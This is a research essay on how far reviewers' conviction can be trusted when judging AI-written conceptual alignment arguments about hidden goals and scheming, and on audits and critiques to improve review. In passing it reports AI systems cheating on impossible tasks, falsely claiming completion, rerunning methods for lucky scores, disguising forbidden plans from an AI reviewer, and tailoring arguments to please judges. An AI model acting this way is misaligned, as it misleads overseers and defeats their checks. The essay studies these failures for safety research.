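Premises 1 and 2 describe how this research works. Premise 3 comes from experiments, but none of them used conceptual alignment claims, so applying it to those claims is an extrapolation. Premise 4 follows from a simple mathematical model of selection. The main experiment with human evaluators supports it, though faults in the training set-up probably inflated the effect. The conclusion is only that undetected errors are possible, with no estimate of how common they are.

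### Claims that nobody can test in time

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it. People judge some work mainly by whether a number improved, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, people have to interpret experiments or check mathematics, and new data can show that they were wrong. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods can settle the question by the time someone has to evaluate the work. People can only think about it, argue, and come to a view. His main examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future, and some political debates.

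This classification depends on which checks are available, however abstract the ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it made predictions that others could test, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research. A claim can also become testable later. For example, researchers could only speculate about deceptive models until some models were capable enough to experiment on.

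Bowkis and colleagues explain why such a delay is more dangerous in alignment than in most sciences. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. An experiment in 1887 and the theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Science usually corrects its mistakes this way, and a false belief about light did little damage in the meantime. But developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe may deploy it, and the first sign of their mistake could be a catastrophe.

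Developers need to estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment. Under the plan they criticise, each generation of AI agents does much of the research for its successor's assessment. The ten-page argument about hidden goals could be part of such an assessment.

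It is debatable how much conceptual research developers need. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can build AI systems as good at alignment research as the top human experts without a major conceptual advance. But he accepts that someone would still have to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk, and that this is partly conceptual. Even a purely experimental programme would therefore end with a risk estimate that no experiment had settled.

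### What a reviewer's agreement is worth

Carlsmith calls "humans think about it" a "comparatively underpowered mode of evaluation". His evidence is that philosophy and politics have made less clear progress than the sciences and still have far more disagreement. As an example of the same problem in alignment, he cites a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate. Yudkowsky said that both were honest and people still could not work out who was right.

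When reviewers disagree, some of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show how often a typical reviewer is wrong. Carlsmith points out that philosophers agree reasonably well about which work is good, even when they disagree about the answers. That may be enough for his goal of getting AI systems to do research as well as the best people. But someone who needs to know whether a particular method is safe can't rely on that agreement, because good philosophical work can reach a false conclusion.

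In experiments with known answers, the likelihood ratio for a convinced judge ranged from about 1, at which conviction is no evidence that the answer is correct, to about 7. A specialist in alignment may do better than most of those judges, who had little time and often no relevant knowledge. But the highest ratios came from debates in which software verified quotations from a text that contained the answer, and no such text exists for a claim about hidden goals. Nobody has measured the ratio for such claims, and it could lie outside this range.

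An experiment on questions without agreed answers shows why this is hard to measure. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models debate 145 questions about moral dilemmas and contentious matters of opinion, with a less capable model judging every debate. Different pairs of models debated each question, and the models defending each side varied. Even so, on average about 85% of the verdicts on a question went the same way, compared with about 60% expected from random verdicts.

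The researchers suggest that the judge mostly followed its existing beliefs. But some of the dilemmas were fairly clear-cut, so the judge may also have recognised the better answer whoever defended it. The results fit both explanations, and without an answer key we can't tell which is right.

Some errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. When the debaters took turns, so that the second could respond to the first, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings. Speaking order does not affect which answer is right, so some of those verdicts did not depend on the merits.

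The researchers also described a judge whose character clashed with a model's own view, then let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to like, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. A reviewer who finds that an AI system has independently reached the same conclusion should therefore ask whether the system could have guessed the reviewer's view. Since all the judges were language models, these results are only indirect evidence about people.

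### Is judging easier than producing?

One might object that people can often recognise a solution they could not have found. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone with a calculator can check them by multiplying. People are also more demanding about other people's arguments than about their own.

Carlsmith considers the objection that if human researchers could eventually solve the alignment problem without AI, they must be able to recognise a solution when they see one. He replies that this would only show that they can evaluate work by people. Researchers usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to do good research and not just to please them, but they may not have this assurance about an AI system.

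Judging can also require as much invention as writing when the error is something the author never considered, though it is easier when the error is on the page. For example, a single counterexample would disprove the claim that a training method cannot produce hidden goals. A reviewer who is given the counterexample may see at once that it works, as people do with the card puzzle. A reviewer who isn't given it has to think of it, which may be harder than writing the ten pages.

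### True claims that fail to convince

Reviewers who resist weak arguments may also reject true claims. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 in which people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse that humanity never recovers from, by 2100, and 11 sceptics. The worried group were all experts in relevant fields. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction, and the other two were experts.

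Participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Group | Median probability before | Median probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Not all of these small changes came from the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for how little the estimates changed.

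The final medians differ by a factor of more than 150. Both groups had access to the same arguments, so at least one estimate must be far from what those arguments justify. If either group was roughly right, its members spent two months explaining their view to intelligent people who put in long hours, and hardly changed their minds. The project can't show which group, if either, was right.

People can agree on how strong an argument is and still remain far apart because they started with different probabilities. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 5 should move someone at 0.10% to only about 0.5%, but someone at 25% to about 63%. Continued disagreement is therefore not proof that anyone misjudged a particular argument. However, the sceptics' median rose by much less than even one argument of that strength would justify.

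The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, and said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real systems would change their minds. This policy is reasonable if long arguments are often wrong in ways that readers miss. But it also rejects long arguments that are right, so a reviewer who followed it would probably reject the argument about hidden goals whether or not it was sound.

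An agreed test would not have settled the matter either. One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most. But scholars in other fields also seldom give up their theories after working with an opponent. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried such collaboration said it had changed their beliefs or their opponent's, 24% said it had not, and 41% said the answer was complicated.

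### What changes when an AI system writes the argument

Human-written arguments can also be convincing but wrong, and their conceptual claims are no easier for reviewers to test than those in AI-written arguments. Human authors also learn what their reviewers like. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors, but argue that errors in AI-written research will be harder to catch.

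Training on human approval will probably remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that mentions scheming, and the model could infer from the name that it is being tested. Reviewers would also have much more work to read and less time for each piece. Eventually, the arguments may depend on concepts that people can't understand.

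Most of this is prediction. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors by current systems are fairly easy to catch, and the experts who graded two AI-written machine learning papers had no trouble rejecting them. The experiment on training with human approval did not compare AI-written errors with human-written ones.

Carlsmith gives another reason why the same text could be weaker evidence when an AI system wrote it. A detective might believe a suspect's alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented such a detailed and consistent story. A superintelligent suspect could easily invent one, so the detail would prove nothing. Similarly, ten pages of consistent reasoning from a colleague suggest that the colleague has thought hard about the problem, but an AI system can produce them in minutes for almost any conclusion.

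Evidence about who wrote an argument could also come to favour AI systems. Researchers can run the same model on thousands of problems with known answers and examine its internal workings, which they can't do with a colleague. If this showed that the model's arguments were sound much more often than a human expert's, the fact that the model wrote an argument would be a reason to trust it. But it would be difficult to show that a record on problems with known answers carries over to conceptual claims.

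### Would an honest AI solve the problem?

An honest system would point out the weak steps in its own argument and mention evidence against its conclusion. This would remove the danger of paltering and make a reviewer's job much easier. Carlsmith compares the reviewer to a manager checking an employee's code. If the manager has reason to believe that the employee isn't hiding mistakes, a review that catches innocent ones is good enough.

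A system can be honest and wrong. Carro and colleagues point out that a debater who sincerely believes a false answer isn't lying, and might defend it as well as an opponent defends the truth. Selecting for approval can also favour honest mistakes that look right. This is why Bowkis and colleagues can assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming and still expect undetected errors.

Current systems are also not reliably honest. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completion in 29% of cases. The tasks were designed to elicit such behavior, so the rates for ordinary research should be lower. But an open problem in alignment may be a little like an impossible task, since the system may have no good answer.

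Relying on a system's honesty also requires knowing that it is honest. For a powerful system, that is itself an alignment claim, and it may be as hard to test as the claim the system is arguing for.

### Evidence that fails together

A developer would rarely rely on one argument, and several independent arguments for the same conclusion can be much stronger than any of them alone. Bowkis and colleagues warn that arguments from AI systems may be less independent than they look. Copies of one model share training and tend to make the same mistakes. Reviewers share biases, and papers in the same field share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all conclude the next model is not scheming and all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

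Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of such papers when the model is safe and 40% when it is not, so each acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the ten papers were independent, accepting all of them would have a combined ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and would raise the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 99.9%.

Now suppose that the shared theory has a 20% chance of being wrong, whether or not the model is safe. If it is wrong, the reviewer accepts 80% of the papers even when the model is unsafe. The ratio for accepting all ten is then:

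0.8¹⁰ / (0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 5

The probability that the model is safe is now only 83%. More papers based on the same theory hardly raise it, because the ratio can never exceed 1/0.2, or 5, and that limit depends only on how likely the theory is to be wrong. A developer who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident, even if every paper were careful and open about its own uncertainty.

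Agreement among reviewers can be misleading for the same reason. In the project on AI risk, both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is mainly because they would expect their peers to have learned something new. That is sensible if the peers have examined the evidence themselves, but if they too have changed their minds because others did, a whole field can come to accept a single mistake.

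### Automating the testable research first

To address this problem, Carlsmith proposes that developers first automate empirical alignment research, where experiments can expose mistakes. They would then use large amounts of this research to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work.

Recent results make the first half of this plan look realistic. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes work at Anthropic in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. An agent proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, received a score based on several public benchmarks, and then tried to improve the score. For all ten faults, the model trained with the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on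 a benchmark the agents had not seen.

The agents' best methods scored higher than ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the faults. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Here, methods were judged by their scores, so nobody had to find them convincing. Each agent wrote a short paper explaining its method before training began, but an eloquent explanation could not raise the score of a method that didn't work. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. Most of the flagged agents had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases, the agent had tried to get a forbidden plan past an AI reviewer by disguising it, but none of these methods reached the top three for its fault. If the agents had been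 submitting conceptual claims, convincing the reviewer would have been enough to get them accepted.

People still have to decide what the scores mean. Chen and colleagues, for example, checked whether the new training had damaged the models' other abilities. All ten winning methods passed, although the models' scores for following instructions fell in every case, by about 10 to 12 points for five of the faults. The check used too few test questions to catch smaller drops. Anyone can see this from the published figures, but it is harder to judge whether a better score on a deception benchmark means a model would be honest when it had a strong reason to lie. Chen and colleagues call their benchmarks proxies and say the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

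The second half of Carlsmith's plan has to deal with that kind of research. He suggests testing whether physicists who don't know string theory can reproduce recent results with help from an AI system that knows the field but wasn't trained on those results. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people find more of them with AI help. Such experiments would provide some evidence about how reliably a reviewer's conviction indicates that a claim is correct.

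Experiments with planted mistakes would not entirely remove the reliance on what reviewers find convincing. Carlsmith acknowledges that these experiments are hardest to run in the fields that most resemble conceptual alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues add that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on it. Someone would have to argue that the planted mistakes resemble the ones AI systems make in real alignment research, and reviewers would have to decide whether that argument convinced them.

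This is still the strongest objection. It offers a way to reduce the number of claims accepted only because they are convincing, and to learn about the rest from tasks that resemble them more closely than reading questions or logic puzzles do. Whether it succeeds depends partly on time, because developers may have to decide about a powerful model before anyone has done the experiments.

### What the reviewer of the ten-page argument can infer

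The researcher reads the argument about hidden goals, finds no gap in it, and is convinced. She can reasonably infer that it contains none of the mistakes she would normally find in the time she spent. If she has checked every stage of training, she can also be fairly sure that the method never rewards a hidden goal.

She has less basis for judging other steps. The argument also assumes that its definition of a hidden goal covers everything she is worried about, and that training produces only goals that it rewards. Suppose she gives the step about rewards a 95% chance of being right, the definition 80%, and the step about what training produces 60%. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 46%. Each step seemed more likely right than wrong as she read it, which may be why the whole argument convinced her. The claim could still be true if the argument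 fails, but she would need another reason to believe it.

She also needs to know how the argument was produced. Her conviction is better evidence that the argument is correct if the system wrote one draft and listed its doubts than if it wrote a hundred drafts and submitted the one that a reward model scored highest. The ten pages could be identical in both cases, so she can't learn which it was by rereading them.

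A person who accepts an alignment claim because it convinces her doesn't know the likelihood ratio of her conviction, and she could feel equally certain whether that ratio is 1 or 5. Even a ratio of 5 would only raise the claim's probability from 20% to 56%, which is far too low to justify deploying a powerful model without looking for hidden goals.

If a researcher is convinced by an AI system's argument and three colleagues who read it agree with her, she should become more confident, but by less than three independent confirmations would justify, because they all read the same text and probably learned the same theories. Approval from another copy of the system that wrote the argument would add even less.

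If she had not been convinced, she could not have concluded that the claim was false, because she might have missed the point of a sound argument or distrusted it because it was long.

Suppose she accepts the claim and it is false. Other researchers cite it, and developers adopt the training method and stop looking for hidden goals in the models it produces. AI agents may build new safety measurements on the claim, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in such a measurement would spread to all the research that relies on it. The models behave well under testing, as they would whether or not they had a hidden goal, so each new model seems to confirm the claim.

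## Can being convinced be made better evidence?

Reviewers who accept a false claim about hidden goals may never find out that it was false, so they can't learn from the mistake how much to trust their own conviction. A developer can instead test them on arguments it knows are flawed. It can also change how they review, for example by showing them both sides or giving them an AI-written critique. Researchers have tried several such changes on questions with known answers. The gains were mostly modest, and some kinds of help made people less accurate.

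### Planting flaws in the review queue

A developer can audit its reviewers by planting flaws in some arguments like the ones they normally see and mixing them into the queue. The reviewers know that the queue contains planted flaws, but not where. The share of these flawed arguments that they accept is an estimate of their false acceptance rate.

If the reviewers accept 12 of 40 flawed arguments, their estimated acceptance rate for flawed arguments is 30%, but the small sample gives a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. For rates in that range, the table shows how strongly an acceptance indicates that an argument is sound, assuming the reviewers accept 80% of sound arguments.

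| False acceptance rate | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 4.4 | 82% | 53% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 73% | 40% |
| 45% | 1.8 | 64% | 31% |

If a claim had a 20% chance of being true before the argument, this audit can't settle whether it is more likely true or false once accepted. With 160 flawed arguments and the same 30% rate, the interval around that rate would narrow to about 23% to 38%.

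The 80% figure is harder to measure because an argument with no planted flaw may still be unsound. Reviewers should also have to name the flaw when they reject an argument, since someone who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score on the flawed ones.

Medical researchers have run a test like this on over 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, planting nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors, depending on the paper, which is a detection rate of about 30%. The false acceptance rate could be lower than 70%, because a reviewer who finds three serious errors may well reject the paper. But if an argument had only one flaw, equally hard to spot, about 70% of reviewers would miss it.

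Reviewers can also learn from an audit by finding out afterwards which flaws they missed, but the effect may not last. According to a summary of the *BMJ* trial by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing, trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than untrained ones, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, which would make them turn away some good papers along with the bad.

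### Are planted flaws like real ones?

An audit's main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones a model produces unprompted, or of a different kind. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The AI systems had no trouble with his first set, which was very basic, so he made later errors subtler, partly by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The best system then found 71 of the 100 errors and the worst found 30. A detection rate therefore depends as much on who wrote the flaws as on the reviewer, and Litvak doesn't know how closely his errors resemble those in real papers.

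Together, all the systems found 93 of the 100 errors. If the 11 listed systems had missed errors independently of one another, they should have found practically all 100. The seven errors they missed were all deletions. An argument that misleads through true statements also leaves something out, so an audit of reviewers should include omissions as well as false steps.

Planted flaws can be harder to spot than natural ones. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. These bugs were harder for people to spot, and more severe on average, than a set of ChatGPT's own bugs, but that set contained only bugs that a person had already caught. The natural errors that matter most here are the ones every reviewer has missed, and nobody can collect a sample of those.

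Training can also make an audit out of date. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted far more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF than before it, so a developer that tested people with flawed arguments from the earlier model would have badly underestimated how often they accepted the later model's wrong answers. The developer would do better to have the current model argue for claims known to be false, and to select among those arguments the same way it selects real ones. McAleese and colleagues similarly suggest training models to insert errors like those they make themselves, but have not tried it.

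### When checking makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Reviewers can try to improve their judgment by questioning the AI system or looking up its claims. In an encouraging early result, Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people working without it.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best. The researchers suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This would raise their scores without their having evaluated any arguments, and it would stop helping once there were no questions they could answer better than the model. This is only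 a correlation, and harder questions may have led to longer chats. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories, where people had no relevant knowledge to draw on.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The AI system was right 75% of the time, so a person who always agreed with it would have scored 75%.

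The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes the first experiment, in which 192 participants wrote down a probability for each answer, questioned GPT-3.5, and then revised their probabilities. Half of them first read an argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group was more accurate than the model.

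Seeing both arguments made people less deferential. The chat multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for people who had not seen the arguments. They were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. However, their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well overall, probably because trusting a model that is usually right gives good results on average. The cases where the model is wrong matter more when reviewing a safety claim.

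Some people found the right answer by catching the model in a contradiction. That would not work on a model that was consistently wrong, or on one that avoided contradicting itself.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. This guidance did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

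After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But participants often said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as confirmation.

Finding nothing wrong with an answer is weak evidence that it is right, unless the search would probably have exposed a wrong answer. Suppose 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and never for right ones. Then a search that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and should raise the probability that the answer is right from 75% to only 81%. The same reasoning applies to the researcher who looks for a gap in the argument about hidden goals and finds none.

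Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. That is plausible, but a wrong answer can contain many true statements, and even an unbiased reader who looked these up would find support for them. Everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so adding a group that researched the question first would help separate the two explanations.

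### AI-written critiques

A critique can point out flaws that a reviewer would have missed. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find errors in code, and compared it with paid reviewers who had a median of five years' experience with Python. The reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each program, but CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs. Reviewers who started from its critique wrote much more thorough reviews than those working alone.

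CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it removed some of these false alarms, but their reviews still contained more false alarms and trivial complaints than reviews by people alone. In the study, critics that made more claims were more likely to report both real bugs and false ones.

The effect of critiques on a reviewer's likelihood ratio depends on both the flaws they expose and the false alarms they raise. Suppose critiques cut the false acceptance rate in the audit example from 30% to 15%. If false alarms also reduce acceptance of sound arguments from 80% to 60%, the ratio rises from 2.7 to 4. If they reduce it to 40%, the ratio stays at 2.7, and the critiques have only made the reviewer stricter. Counting the extra flaws found is therefore not enough to show that critiques help.

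CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. When it reported a problem, a second rater read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating this much for only 6% of answers first rated flawless. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and there was no answer key to show whether it had found real errors or merely persuaded the second rater.

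The kind of help people get may matter more than the amount. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which people recruited online judged whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker could show them search results, quotations from sources, its reasoning, its verdict, or some combination of these. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least sure about. It was right about 60% of these, and unaided people were right 69% of the time.

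People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73% of the time. This improved their accuracy when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong, so overall they did no better than people without help. Showing people an argument for each verdict avoided this harm but brought no benefit.

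Even the quotations stopped helping in a later round. By then, the participant pool had more practice and unaided people had become more accurate. The version with reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people significantly less accurate. A developer would have to keep testing whether its reviewers still benefit from the help.

These were factual sentences, which a quotation can often settle. For the argument about hidden goals, the equivalent might be a critic that points to a relevant experiment, or to the page where a definition changes, without giving a verdict. Nobody has tested such a critic on conceptual claims.

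### Feedback after the consequences

People often judge advice better once they have seen where it led. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this in *RLHS* to train chatbots that advise shoppers. They trained one version on ratings given at the end of the chat, and another on ratings given after a language model had simulated what happened next, such as whether a television the shopper bought had the resolution they needed. The same language model also played the shopper and gave all the ratings used in training.

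The researchers then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products, and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Utility in the table is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for none, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on its price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
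|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the chat, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, although one had usually led them to a purchase they regretted. Their satisfaction was significantly correlated with how well they had actually done only for the other chatbot. Changing the training, rather than the people, had made first impressions better evidence.

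This approach is hard to apply to the claim about hidden goals, because the real outcome may never be visible, or may be a disaster. A developer could simulate the outcome instead, but building an accurate simulator would require knowing whether the training method produces hidden goals, which is the question under review. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead, because nothing the chatbot says can change the simulated outcome. That would make the arguments more honest, but the simulator's answer could still be wrong.

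Some conceptual claims become testable after a few years. A developer that recorded its reviewers' verdicts on those claims could later check them against the results and learn something about how accurate the reviewers were, though the claims that become testable may not be typical of the rest.

### Reviewing a claim with no known answer

Four other procedures don't require knowing the correct answer. A reviewer can restate the argument in plain premises, record an opinion on the conclusion before reading the argument, ask what observations would contradict the claim, and reach a verdict before talking to other reviewers.

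Restated, the argument about hidden goals might have only two premises, that the method never rewards a hidden goal and that training produces only the goals the method rewards. The reviewer can then see that the conclusion depends on the second premise, even if the original ten pages spent only a paragraph on it. Replacing "hidden goal" with a neutral letter might also help, since people are better at spotting invalid arguments when they don't already believe the conclusion. Restating also removes jargon and extra length, which may have swayed judges in AI debates, but no experiment described here tested whether restating makes judges more accurate. Reviewers should probably write the restatement themselves, because an AI system may correct an error in the argument while rewording it, as GPT-6 Astra did when it translated a faulty proof into Lean.

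Many experiments on persuasion had people record their view first, but only to measure how much it changed. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which having to decide before seeing an AI system's advice reduced over-reliance on it. Recording a view first does not remove the problem, since everyone in both experiments on confirmation bias did so. But it does let reviewers check how much weight they gave an argument. If a reviewer wrote 20% before reading and 90% afterwards, she has treated the argument as having a likelihood ratio of 36. The highest ratio in the debate experiments was about 7, so she needs a good reason to treat her judgment of this argument as evidence five times as strong.

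Reviewers could ask what observation a claim rules out, though this too is only a proposal. The claim about hidden goals rules out any model with a hidden goal, but testing might not reveal one. Its second premise is easier to test because it also rules out harmless goals that training never rewarded, and researchers could look for those in small models. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a counterexample, or the argument's defenders could explain one away. Even then, the result might settle little, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk. If a reviewer can't name anything a claim rules out, the claim could still be true, but if it is false, no later result will show that.

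Independent review has the most evidence behind it, though none of that evidence concerns conceptual claims. When Jain and colleagues combined the separate judgments of several unaided people by majority vote, accuracy on their full set of sentences rose from 75% to 81%. Votes weighted by confidence also did well in the debates on unfamiliar science, where discussion added nothing. One case suggests that a reviewer can lose independence even without talking to colleagues. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system in which AI critics check AI-written proofs, a critic that had followed the work on one problem accepted incomplete versions of the proof seven times, while a critic that came to each version fresh rejected them all.

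An AI-written critique can make reviewers less independent too. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) notes that a detailed critique can influence which problems people focus on, so reviewers who read the same one may all miss the same flaw. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes an experiment in which students would submit a review they could not change, then either receive AI feedback or keep working alone for the same time. This would show whether the feedback helps more than the extra time.

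Reviewers should still discuss the argument after writing down their verdicts and reasons, because discussion works well when someone can demonstrate that an answer is correct. If four reviewers accept the argument about hidden goals and the fifth finds a counterexample, the others should check it instead of counting votes.
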